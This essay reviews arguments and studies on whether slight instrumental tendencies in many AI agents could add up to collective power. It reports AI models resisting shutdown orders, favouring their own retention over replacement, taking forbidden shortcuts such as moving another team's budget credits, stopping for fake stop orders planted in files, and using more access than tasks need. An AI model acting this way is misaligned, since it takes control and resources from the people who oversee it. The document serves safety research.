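# Whether slight instrumental tendencies in individual AI agents add up to collective power

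## The argument that small tendencies add up

An AI agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions to complete a task, using tools such as a web browser, a programming environment or a payment account. Since the late 2000s, some researchers have argued that agents with very different tasks would all tend to acquire money, computing power and access to systems, and to keep themselves running, because these help with almost any task. Most of that work concerns highly capable agents that acquire a great deal. Another worry is that very large numbers of ordinary agents, each acquiring almost nothing, might together move a significant share of resources and control from people to AI systems, though the total might also come to very little.

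Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer records from one storage service to another and gives it an access key, a string of characters that lets anyone who has it read and change the records. The agent moves the records, checks that none are missing and reports that it has finished, but it doesn't cancel the key, which still works. Nobody has been harmed, and the key would even be useful if the agent had to fix a mistake the next week. If agents finished ten million such jobs in a year and one in a hundred ended this way (these figures are invented), there would be a hundred thousand working keys that no current task requires. Companies already have a similar problem with the accounts of departed employees, which is usually just a nuisance for the security team. According to the argument that small tendencies add up, the problem could become something worse with AI agents.

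### Agents, permissions and goals

Each running copy of a model is an instance. If the company splits its records into forty batches and runs the agent on all of them at once, it is running forty instances of one model. A permission is the right to read, change or spend something, usually granted through a credential such as a key or token. The access key gave permission to change customer records, and a company card number gives permission to spend the company's money.

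An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. In the example, the agent's final goal is to have the records in the new place, and having a working key is an instrumental goal. "Goal" here means an outcome that the agent's actions steer towards, which need not involve an inner life. Even in this minimal sense, the word may fit some AI systems badly.

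Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with many different final goals will tend to pursue the same instrumental ones. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, illustrates it with an OpenAI experiment that trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulation with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. Yet the hiders learned to wall themselves in with blocks, the seekers learned to bring up a ramp and climb over, and the hiders then learned to grab the ramp first and lock it inside with them. The two teams had opposite final goals but competed for the same objects. It is a toy case, and Carlsmith adds that the trainers were not trying to discourage the behaviour (they seem to have designed the set-up to see whether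 tool use would emerge).

An instrumental tendency is a tendency to do something because it helps with other goals. It can be as strong as the hiders' tendency to control the ramp, or too weak to notice in a single agent.

### Five premises

The argument that faint tendencies lead to a large shift of control has several steps, which are easy to conflate. The five premises below are a reconstruction, since no source cited here sets them out in quite this form.

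1. Tendency: agents lean slightly towards keeping access, gathering resources and staying in operation.
2. Pooling: what separate agents hold can count as one quantity of power.
3. Persistence: the gains outlast the task in which an agent made them.
4. Growth: the gains do not disappear as fast as agents make new ones, or they breed further gains.
5. Transfer: the gains come at people's expense.

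The important word in Tendency is "lean". If agents rent computing power for their tasks and always get the amount wrong by one unit, too much as often as too little, the errors nearly cancel over a million tasks. Chance alone would seldom leave a surplus of more than two or three thousand units. If the agents instead err upwards 51 times in 100, the expected surplus is twenty thousand. No observer could detect this bias in a single task, but it dominates the total. Keys are a less clear case. Nothing offsets a stray key, so stray keys would add up even if the agents were merely forgetful and had no instrumental tendency. But forgetfulness leaves useless keys as often as useful ones, and a line in the agent's checklist would probably cure it. An agent with a real lean would keep the useful keys more often and might work around the checklist.

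Small amounts of power do not necessarily add up when different AI instances hold them. A hundred thousand keys, each known only to an instance that worked for a different customer, do not give a hundred thousand times the power of one key. They come closer to that if the instances can share them, or if a later instance can find and use them all. Even without cooperation, separate holdings could together leave people unable to steer something that matters to them. Carlsmith compares this to the position of chimpanzees, who have no say in how the world is run even though no single person or institution rules it.

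Stray keys do not persist if every key expires at midnight. If they do persist, growth in their number depends on how fast agents leave new ones and how fast companies cancel them. If agents leave a hundred thousand new stray keys a year, and companies find and cancel half of the existing ones each year, the total rises towards two hundred thousand and levels off. It keeps rising only if companies fall behind, the number of jobs keeps growing, or stray keys help agents obtain more keys.

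An agent can gain a permission without any transfer of power, because the company can keep its own access in full. AI agents could also increase their total holdings while their share of everyone's holdings stays flat, because people gain too. And control can change hands without any instrumental tendency, since people may give it away, which is the concern of the literature on gradual disempowerment.

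The argument requires all five premises to hold, but multiplying their separate probabilities can make the conclusion look too unlikely. Five independent premises at 70% each would yield about 17%. Carlsmith, whose own argument has six steps, warns that people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so a longer list lowers the product, and that they struggle to judge how much the truth of one premise should raise their confidence in the next. Both warnings apply here. For example, if a model's instances shared information readily, Pooling and Persistence would both be more likely.

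### Where the argument comes from

Instrumental convergence entered the AI literature with the example of a chess-playing robot. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) claimed that even a chess robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself and steal resources, unless its designers took great care. A robot that is switched off plays no more chess, so any action that lets someone switch it off scores very low by the robot's own goal. Space, time, free energy and matter help with almost any goal, so the robot also has a reason to acquire them and no built-in reason to care whom it harms in doing so.

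*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems will have such dispositions, which it calls "drives" and defines as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro expected them in many designs because he thought advanced systems would come to resemble the rational agents of economic theory. Inconsistent preferences, for example, are wasteful. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste money travelling in circles, and others can exploit the flaw. Markets and evolution remove only the flaws that some competitor is currently exploiting, but Omohundro argued that a system able to examine and rewrite itself would have reason to remove them all. The argument is therefore strongest for an agent that is close to fully rational, and gives much less reason to expect anything definite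 of one that loses track of its task partway through.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue several of the same things, because having them would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. For instance, an agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own survival. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. Most people fill out their tax returns for instrumental reasons, and nobody would say that they have a drive to do so.

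Two of his remarks bear on the small-scale version. He held that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise an instrumental reason, which would make the tendency faint in weak agents and stronger in their successors. He also pointed out that software agents can copy themselves, and that advanced ones might swap memories and skills. A population of them might then work more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate persons, and it could make more sense to tell agents apart by their final goals than by which copy is running. This is about the most favourable case for Pooling, but it does not describe forty instances that serve forty customers and share nothing, even if all forty run the same model.

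### Carlsmith's aggregate premise

Carlsmith's is the best-known argument that explicitly adds up the behaviour of many systems. Its six premises, all dated to 2070, are roughly as follows. It becomes possible to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy or hacking, that make plans, and that understand how gaining power would affect those plans. There are strong incentives to build them. Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than ones that would not, yet still look attractive to deploy. Some of the deployed systems then seek power in high-impact ways. This power-seeking "will scale (in aggregate)" until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity. That outcome is an existential catastrophe. In 2021 Carlsmith put the probability that all six premises hold at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to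 more than 10%.

Carlsmith's fifth premise is that some misaligned power-seeking will add up to the permanent disempowerment of humanity. He gave it 40%, conditional on the earlier premises, under which power-seeking has already caused more than a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. That damage is counted collectively, so in principle a great many small acts could cause it. But the systems he has in mind are highly capable and strategically aware, and they seek power because their objectives are defective. An agent that leaves a key active after moving some customer records meets none of these conditions. He also grants that much power-seeking is not particularly harmful.

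Another passage, on why companies might release risky systems, comes closer. Carlsmith observes there that any one release may add little to the danger, because misbehaviour is improbable or its possible scale is limited. Over time and across many companies these small risks accumulate, and systems that never coordinate could together cause a catastrophe that nobody can trace to any one system or release. This mixes small probabilities with small effects. If each release has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, a million releases will probably cause at least one. The five premises instead concern harmless acts that happen every time, and repeating those a million times matters only if their results accumulate.

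### Whether numbers can supply the degree

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often blur. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, such as money or power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would in fact pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they would pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Each claim is much stronger than the one before. Hardly anyone seeks control of the whole world, for example. Thorstad wants his salary because money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

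Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments, including the mathematical theorems about power-seeking, fail to establish the catastrophic version. He accepts that AI systems may have slightly wrong goals. A system that valued people drinking green tea a little too much would be misaligned, because its makers would not want it to have that goal, but it would give nobody a reason to fear for humanity. He thinks such fear would require agents that are drastically indifferent to human disempowerment, or that value something else so highly that it outweighs the loss.

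The objection concerns how far a single agent pursues power. It does not directly address the key example, in which no agent pursues power to an alarming degree but a million agents together might. Thorstad's own account of restraint gives one reason to take this possibility seriously. He leaves the bank alone because the harm to others outweighs the gain, but that reason does not apply when an act does no visible harm. Carlsmith makes a related point that few people devote themselves to founding a billion-dollar company, since the returns to the effort are too low, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. A tendency too weak to motivate great effort can still show when acting on it takes little. Leaving a key active takes even less effort, since cancelling it is the extra step. Training will presumably select strongly against the power-seeking that developers can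 observe, but an act this small is easy to overlook.

The salary example, however, suggests the opposite. Hundreds of millions of people want a somewhat larger salary year after year, and their combined earnings are enormous. They have not taken control of anything as a result, because they spend the money on separate ends and compete with one another for it. Large numbers alone therefore produce a large total, but not collective power. Climate change, Carlsmith's analogy for risks that nobody has enough reason to prevent, shows what else is needed. One car journey emits a negligible amount of carbon dioxide, but the gas mixes into a single atmosphere, stays there for a very long time, builds up because people add it faster than it leaves, and warms everyone. Physical and chemical processes produce these equivalents of Pooling, Persistence, Growth and Transfer without anyone arranging them.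 Companies, by contrast, decide whether an access key expires, who else can use it and whether its owner can revoke it.

People can also make corrections badly, or not at all. Carlsmith expects people to correct a good deal of AI misbehaviour, and thinks alarming incidents would lead to product recalls, new laws and stricter practices. A laboratory can easily correct an AI system that tries to open a Bitcoin wallet, if it notices the attempt, but a system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers is very hard to remove. Any administrator can cancel a stray key in a minute, but none of the 100,000 stray keys causes an incident that would lead anyone to look for it.

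## Slight tendencies to avoid shutdown and take resources

The premise that agents have these tendencies is the only one that researchers can test on a single agent, and they have run many such tests since 2025. They put a model in a simulated workplace or a programming task, give it a chance to ignore an order to stop or to take resources it has no right to, and count how often it does so. The rates range from zero to more than 90% of runs. Much of that variation comes from the design of the tests, and the rates don't measure how much the agent gains.

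### How often and how much

Two numbers define a tendency: how often agents act on it per task and how much they gain each time. Their product is the average gain per task. As an invented example, suppose that in one task out of 20, agents of one kind keep €1 of computing credit that they should have returned, while agents of another kind take €5,000 from somebody's budget once in 100,000 tasks. Both kinds gain five cents per task on average, so each would have about €500,000 after ten million tasks.

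The petty agents take their total in half a million acts, so it hardly varies. The thieves need only about a hundred acts, and luck could easily make that 80 or 120. A company that ran ten thousand tasks would lose about €500 to the petty agents, one euro at a time, but would have a nine-in-ten chance of losing nothing to the thieves. One theft of €5,000 would probably start an investigation, though, while a missing euro would not. The argument that small tendencies add up applies to the one-euro losses. The large thefts are closer to Carlsmith's worry about many releases that each carry a tiny risk of disaster, and people have more chance to react to these thefts.

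In real tests, the gain from these behaviors is harder to measure. An agent that ignores an order to stop may gain one more step of work. Nearly all the studies below report only how often agents behave this way, so nobody can calculate a total gain from them without guessing how much each instance adds.

### Mistakes and unclear orders

An agent that keeps working after an order to stop may do so because staying in operation helps it finish its task, which would make the act instrumental. It may also have made a mistake, received contradictory instructions, been playing a role, or repeated a pattern that its training rewarded. The best way to distinguish an instrumental act from the others is to change the situation only so that the act no longer helps the agent finish its task. If the act is instrumental, it should then become rarer.

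It can be hard to tell whether an agent avoided shutdown by mistake. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted orders to stop into records of half-finished programming work. The agent could respond by stopping, postponing, refusing or asking for proof that the order was genuine. In one set of records, 18.5% of the responses that the researchers scored as disobedient agreed to stop, mentioned no unfinished work and asked for no delay, yet selected the option to postpone. That looks like a mistake, but the selected option alone can't rule out that the agent was politely carrying on.

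The main difficulty with the best-known shutdown experiment is that it gave models contradictory instructions. In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a notice warned the model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that, of the thirteen models tested, the three most capable (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

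Explicit instructions to accept shutdown greatly changed how often models interfered with it. In an early round summarised in Chin's *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), o3 interfered in 79 of 100 runs without such an instruction and in 7 of 100 with one. In the larger study, a request from the user to comply lowered the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the request gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports the opposite for Grok 4, a rise from 93% to 97% under stricter wording. The two accounts may describe different conditions, because Palisade tested its instruction both in the user's message and in the system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model before any user writes to it).

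*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, describes rebuilding the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro and running each version a thousand times. The scoring was stricter than Palisade's, counting any response other than immediately asking for the next problem as disobedience, even if the model only looked round its files first. When the instructions didn't mention shutdown, Gemini obeyed in 7% of runs. An advance warning that it must comply raised this to 84%. When the instructions also made clear that shutdown took precedence over the maths, and that the model should keep asking for problems, it obeyed in all thousand runs. It still did so when told that it would be wiped and replaced with a newer model. o3 and o4-mini also obeyed every time under the clarified instructions, over 500 runs each.

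Rajamanoharan and Nanda also ran a version in which the order to shut down arrived only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time, without any clarification. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the models had been trying to finish what they took to be the main job, and that the episode pointed to accidents caused by unclear orders more than to a survival drive. But they noted that their results leave room for a mild preference for self-preservation, which this set-up is too noisy to measure. A thousand obedient runs are strong evidence against a strong drive but not against a very weak one. A model that resisted once in a thousand runs on average would still show no resistance in a thousand runs about 37% of the time.

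In the comments, a reader argued that the models had reasoned instrumentally all along, since they saw that shutdown would prevent them from finishing, and that they simply gave explicit instructions more weight once they had them. One of the post's authors distinguished narrow instrumental convergence, in which a model avoids shutdown because it would interrupt the current task, from a general kind, in which training leaves a model inclined to preserve itself whatever the task. He saw evidence only for the narrow kind, though he didn't claim to have ruled out the general one. The reader didn't think there was a difference, arguing that an agent that reasons this way about one task will reason the same way about most others.

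Narrow reasoning about the current task would be enough for slight tendencies to add up across millions of agents while their tasks last, but it gives an agent no reason to keep anything afterwards. The customer-records agent has finished its job, so the stray key does nothing for that job. The models' perfect compliance after the maths problems also suggests that they had no further use for staying on. A tendency to keep things beyond the task would need another source, such as a goal that extends past the task or an expectation of similar work later.

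### Playing a part and repeating a habit

A model can also write as though it wants to survive when survival would not help with any task. *Justice After Identity* (2026) calls this simulated self-interest and distinguishes it from instrumental self-preservation, in which continued operation serves an assigned goal. (The paper also sets apart the possibility that a system experiences its own existence as valuable, which no test described here could detect.)

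Role-play is hard to rule out in the largest test of self-preservation bias. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether to replace an AI system with a rival that scored slightly better on standard tests. Each model judged the same 1,000 cases twice, once as the installed system and once as the rival. The self-preservation rate is the share of cases in which a model recommended keeping the installed system when playing that system, but replacing it when playing the rival. Rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a fast version of Grok 4, and 13 of the 23 models exceeded 40%. A model that tossed a coin would score 25%, but it would recommend the other system in both roles just as often, and the researchers found that this was extremely rare.

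The bias was strongest when the rival was less than two percentage points better. Biased models often brought up switching costs and operational risks that weren't in the case when they played the installed system, but they dismissed those same costs when they played the rival. Longer reasoning before the answer reduced the bias. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 69.8% at its lowest reasoning setting and 37.9% at its highest.

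This resembles a slight tendency that settles close calls. But the models were answering questions in an assigned role, and a model playing the installed system may argue for that system because the role calls for it. No recommendation affected any running model. Companies assign roles too, though. If a company asks its purchasing agent every year whether to renew the agent's own contract, a biased answer costs the company the same amount whether or not the agent is just playing a role.

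Learned habits are harder still to separate from instrumental acts. Palisade's preferred explanation, quoted in Live Science, is that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) teaches some models to put completing tasks above following instructions carefully, though Palisade said this needs further work. A habit of finishing tasks would produce almost the same behaviour as a calculation that shutdown would prevent finishing. Either would lead a model to resist shutdown while its maths problems are unfinished and allow it once they are done.

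The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about two older studies of self-preservation. Both are weak evidence for it, but neither can distinguish an instrumental motive from simpler patterns that the scenario's design triggers. Both also used acute crises, such as an imminent replacement, and neither tested subtle forms of self-preservation, such as gradually acquiring resources, which are the forms that matter for whether slight tendencies add up.

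### Seven office jobs with a shortcut

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) is the most careful attempt to separate these causes. It tested ten models on seven simulated office jobs, each in eight versions, and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The agents typed commands in a terminal and had access to policy documents, logs and tools. Every job had an official procedure and a shortcut that the instructions never mentioned.

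In three of the jobs, the shortcut meant taking resources. The agent could pass an audit by moving funds through a restricted reserve, cover a budget shortfall with another team's credits, or submit a computing job under a higher-priority account that wasn't its own. In three others, it meant staying in operation or continuing the work. The agent could override a maintenance freeze, protect a training run from cost controls that were about to end it, or keep its virtual machine from closing on schedule. In the last job, answering support tickets, the agent could leave hidden notes for its own future sessions. Automatic checks of the simulated system's state determined whether the agent had taken the shortcut.

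Agents took it in 86 of the 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. The table gives the count for each version. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues state the counts for the baseline and the blocked route, and the other six follow from the differences and total they report.

| Version of the job | Shortcuts in 210 runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open (baseline) | 4 | 1.9% |
| Baseline with monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
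| Baseline with vague rules about the shortcut | 14 | 6.7% |
| Baseline with success described as critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| Critical success plus existential stakes | 3 | 1.4% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

The overall 5.1% combines quite different situations, and it includes 18 runs in which the agent broke no rule because the rules allowed the shortcut. In the four versions with a clear ban and an open official route, agents took the shortcut in 17 of 840 runs, or 2.0%. Blocking the official route added 15.7 percentage points to the baseline. Even then, agents did not take the shortcut in more than four out of five runs, and the job mostly went unfinished. Telling the agent that success was critical made no difference, which would be odd if the model weighed the rules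 against the stakes.

When the shortcut was permitted, making it useless reduced its use by 7.6 percentage points, to one case in 210. A clumsy agent, or one with a fixed habit of using whatever tools it finds, should have used the useless shortcut more often than that. So usefulness seems to drive at least part of the behaviour, as Tendency requires. But no version had a shortcut that was both forbidden and useless, so it is unclear how much of the rule-breaking has the same cause.

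Rates varied widely between models. Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%. These two accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while the other eight models averaged 2.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The budget, maintenance and virtual-machine jobs accounted for 73 of the 86 cases. In one blocked version of the budget job, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, were each 500 credits short after trying everything the rules allowed. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job incomplete. GLM-5.1 transferred another team's credits and noted that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later.

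Each model had only 168 runs, so a model that took no shortcuts may still take them occasionally. A model that takes a shortcut once in a hundred runs would have nearly a one-in-five chance of taking none in 168. For a model that takes one once in a thousand runs, that chance is about 85%, yet it would take about ten thousand shortcuts across ten million comparable opportunities.

Other models then reviewed the records of all 86 cases. In 83 of them, the records supported the reading that the agent had taken a shortcut towards its task. The other three seem to be errors or doubtful calls by the automatic checks (in two, the agent was apparently only reading files). In 78 of the 83, the agent's own text linked the shortcut to the task, and in 74 it had tried the official route first. This pattern fits an agent trying to finish a job better than one seeking power.

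Simple changes to the instructions made the agents take the shortcut much less often. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models on the three worst jobs, with the official route always blocked, the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Each of three changes reduced this to 4 of 18: a reminder of the policy, a more specific rule, or an approved way to report that the job was stuck. The samples are small, and most of the remaining cases came from Gemini 3 Flash.

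Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues recorded agents' behavior but not their goals, so they do not claim to have confirmed instrumental convergence. They found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users, and they don't treat a false statement in an agent's final report as proof of deliberate deception. They also warn against reading the rates as estimates of risk in deployment. The runs were short, with no live users, long-running memory, coordination between agents or irreversible consequences. An agent without lasting memory can't accumulate much, and one that works alone can't pool anything, so the experiment leaves Pooling and Persistence open.

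Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues describe a March 2026 study by Mia Hopman and colleagues as the closest to their own. Hopman's team put agents in realistic situations where they could preserve themselves, acquire resources or guard their goals. They found low base rates, which were highly sensitive to short additions to the prompt that encouraged the agent to act on its own initiative. They counted only covert pursuit of goals that nobody had given the agent, so their rates can't be compared directly with the 5.1%.

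### Orders to stop in the middle of real work

The newest shutdown rates come from Biyani and colleagues, who tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Grok 4.6, in 63,000 trials. They used records of agents fixing software bugs, agents doing varied command-line tasks, and real developers working with a coding agent. At ten points in each record, they inserted one of six messages meant to end the work, such as a plain "stop", a notice of an emergency elsewhere or a warning that the budget was nearly spent, and observed what the model did next.

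Models failed to comply in 0.8% of the bug-fixing trials, 3.6% of the command-line trials and 1.4% of the trials with real sessions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in all three settings, while Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, reached 11.7% on the command-line tasks. The stated reasons were mundane. In many responses, the models put the task first or said it was nearly done. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 asked to postpone because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". More than half of the disobedient responses in the bug-fixing trials gave no reason.

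Agents sometimes appear to resist an order to stop because they suspect it is forged, and a company would want them to be suspicious. In the main trials, the agent could check a digital signature on the order. In a smaller run without that option, Fable 5's rate of disobedience on the command-line tasks rose from 0% to 23%. The researchers also planted fake stop orders in files that the agents read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely disobeyed a genuine order, stopped for 26 of 32 fakes, while Fable 5 stopped for only one. A low rate of disobedience can therefore mean that a model will stop no matter who gives the order.

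Disobedience after a successful signature check is the cleanest measure. It occurred in roughly 0.2% of the bug-fixing trials, 0.4% of the trials with command-line tasks and 0.9% of those with real sessions, making up about a quarter, a ninth and three fifths of the disobedient responses in each. This tendency is about as slight as any that has been measured, and it appeared in every setting. What the agents gained by it is unknown and was probably very little, because each trial recorded only the next response and blocked any commands in it from running. An agent that did one more thing and then stopped would count the same as one that never stopped.

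The method also misses agents that avoid the shutdown order in the first place. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent would score as perfectly obedient if it persuaded its operator never to shut it down. They also tested only goals given in the agent's instructions, so their results don't cover goals a model might have picked up in training.

### What a test rate can say about deployment

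A test rate measures how often agents do something when they have the opportunity, so the number of acts in deployment also depends on how often the opportunity arises. Suppose one real task in a thousand offers a forbidden shortcut, and the official route is blocked in a tenth of those cases. At the rates in *Instrumental Choices* (17.6% when the route is blocked and 2.0% when it is open), agents would take about 360 shortcuts in ten million tasks. Applying a 5.1% test rate to all ten million tasks would give 510,000. The one-in-a-thousand figure is a guess, and nobody has published a good estimate for ordinary office work. That uncertainty affects the total more than whether the test rate is 2% or 5%.

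The wording of the rules would matter as well. Companies often write vague policies and contradictory instructions, and vagueness alone more than tripled the baseline rate in *Instrumental Choices*. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that clear orders remove resistance, which is reassuring about what careful operators can achieve but is weaker evidence of what a million hurried ones will do. They called the result accident risk, and accidents that all tend in the same direction also add up, though standard wording might prevent most of them.

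Models that suspect a test may behave differently from models in real use, so tests could understate or overstate these tendencies. A model might behave better because it expects somebody to read the transcript, or it might treat the obstacle as a puzzle. In a third of its disobedient runs in the maths experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro considered in its written reasoning whether the shutdown notice was the real challenge, and the share rose to 89% after an advance warning. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found only 11 clear signs of such suspicion in 1,680 runs, but a model may suspect a test without writing it down. The recorded developer sessions in *ShutdownMod* came closest to looking real. Outside models that judged the transcripts rated them about as likely to be tests as genuine deployment records.

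Rates from tests designed to find misbehaviour are the least informative about ordinary use. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit of their own rates in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They deliberately searched for scenarios in which models misbehave and adjusted the details to particular models, so a low rate for another model may only mean that they hadn't found the version that would trigger the behaviour. They add that twenty runs per model are enough to show that a behaviour recurs but not to rank the models.

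Simple tests can still predict some behaviour. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored thirteen models on misaligned motives (including self-preservation and power-seeking), dangerous capabilities and the ability to escape monitoring. They multiplied the three scores, reasoning that loss of control requires all three, and compared the result with how often each model pursued a harmful goal undetected in 400 simulated cases. The correlation was 0.84. For individual scenarios it fell to 0.57, which would account for only about a third of the variation. Both the scores and the outcomes came from simulations, so this shows that one kind of test predicts another.

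### A trait of a few models or of all

People who argue that small tendencies add up usually imagine a mild trait that all agents share. The evidence for this is mixed. Most models tested show some behavior of this kind, but the rates differ enormously, and a few models account for most of the cases in each study. In 11 of 20 runs of Lynch and colleagues' main scenario, set in an AI laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered an experiment it objected to. One other model took a single covert step, and the remaining ten took none in 200 runs combined. Thorstad similarly points out that in Palisade's study, the shutdown resistance that persisted despite clear instructions came mostly from Grok 4. He thinks most of the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

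The worst-performing models also differ between tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro took shortcuts more than almost any other model in *Instrumental Choices*, yet in *ShutdownMod* it obeyed at least 98.9% of the genuine orders in every setting. Grok 4 stood out for resisting shutdown in 2025, while Grok 4.6's resistance rate never exceeded 0.4% in the main *ShutdownMod* trials. If each model had a single underlying disposition to hold on to power, the rankings would probably agree more closely, though some disagreement is inevitable because the tests differ in many ways.

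General ability doesn't explain the differences either. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities but that Gemini 3 Pro failed more often. Migliarini and colleagues found no link between self-preservation rates and scores on a hard science exam. Bostrom expected more intelligent agents to recognise instrumental reasons more reliably, and extra reasoning gives a model more opportunity to do so. Huang and colleagues found stronger misaligned motives when Alibaba's Qwen models reasoned before answering, but in the replacement test, reasoning made Qwen models less biased. At present, developers' training choices seem to matter more than intelligence, which is good news in so far as developers can change them.

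A tendency concentrated in a few models can still produce a large total, because the total depends on the average rate across all the tasks that agents perform, and popular models count for more in that average. At the rates in *Instrumental Choices*, agents would take the shortcut in about 2.5% of the relevant tasks if the two Gemini models handled 2% of them, and in 11% if the two models handled 60%. Concentration makes correction easier, because a single developer can retrain a misbehaving model. But it also means that all the instances of a popular model have the same tendency, and that the total can jump when the developer releases a new version. In the replacement test, the self-preservation rate was 20.3% for GPT-5.1 and 61.3% for its successor, GPT-5.2.

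## Taking more access than the task needs

In most of the tests so far, an agent could gain something only by breaking a rule or ignoring an order. An agent can also go beyond what its task needs without breaking any rule, by using powerful access that somebody has already given it. Suppose an agent has to change the name of one employee's manager. One of its tools makes the change through the personnel system, which checks and logs it. Another writes straight to the staff database and skips the checks. If the agent is allowed to use both and picks the database, the record will be correct and probably nobody will notice.

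Under the principle of least privilege, an old rule in computer security, a program or user should have only the access its task requires. The rule limits the damage when a program makes a mistake or an attacker takes it over. Its classic statement is in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975).

People and ordinary software often break the rule. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and another study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated jobs on the code-hosting site GitHub had more access than they needed. This can happen without any instrumental tendency, because working out what a job needs is tedious and unused access seldom causes enough trouble for someone to remove it. Agents make the problem worse, according to *Authorization Architectures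 for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), because they are valued for their flexibility, which tempts developers to give them many tools and credentials at the start. Excess access is therefore the most ordinary form the tendency could take. A forbidden shortcut may come up in one task in a thousand, but an agent with many tools can use a more powerful tool than it needs in almost any task.

### Using, asking and keeping

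An agent can exceed least privilege by using a stronger tool when a weaker one would do, by asking for or accepting more access, or by keeping access, such as access keys, after the task ends. The main studies of this behavior measure only the use of stronger tools.

There is less research on requests for access. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested phone-operating agents on permission pop-ups and found that they did not consistently apply least privilege. Their answers varied with the task and the app requesting permission. Asking for access can also be the cautious choice. *DelegationBench* (2026) describes an earlier test in which agents exceeded their authorisation in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and agents that asked the user first exceeded it less often.

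An agent that picks the stronger of two tools uses access it already had, so the choice doesn't directly increase the access AI agents hold. It could do so indirectly in two ways. Some tools make lasting changes where temporary ones would do. And a company that removes unused permissions would keep the stronger tool because it is in regular use, though none of these studies tested whether that happens.

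### When a weaker tool fails

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave eleven models 544 simulated tasks, including the change of manager. Each task came with three weaker and three stronger tools, any one of which could finish the job alone. Two AI models checked that this was true of every tool, and human reviewers removed doubtful cases. The agent had up to five turns. The first call to each weaker tool returned a temporary error unrelated to permissions, and a second call worked. The stronger tools always worked.

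The over-privileged tool use rate is the share of tasks in which the agent called a stronger tool while at least one weaker tool remained untried. Six of the eleven models exceeded 30%. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, had the highest rate at 64.9%, while GPT-5.2 scored 9.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.6%. An agent that tried the six tools in random order until one worked would score 95%, because it would start with all three weaker tools only one time in twenty. Even Qwen3-8B therefore favoured the weaker tools compared with choosing at random.

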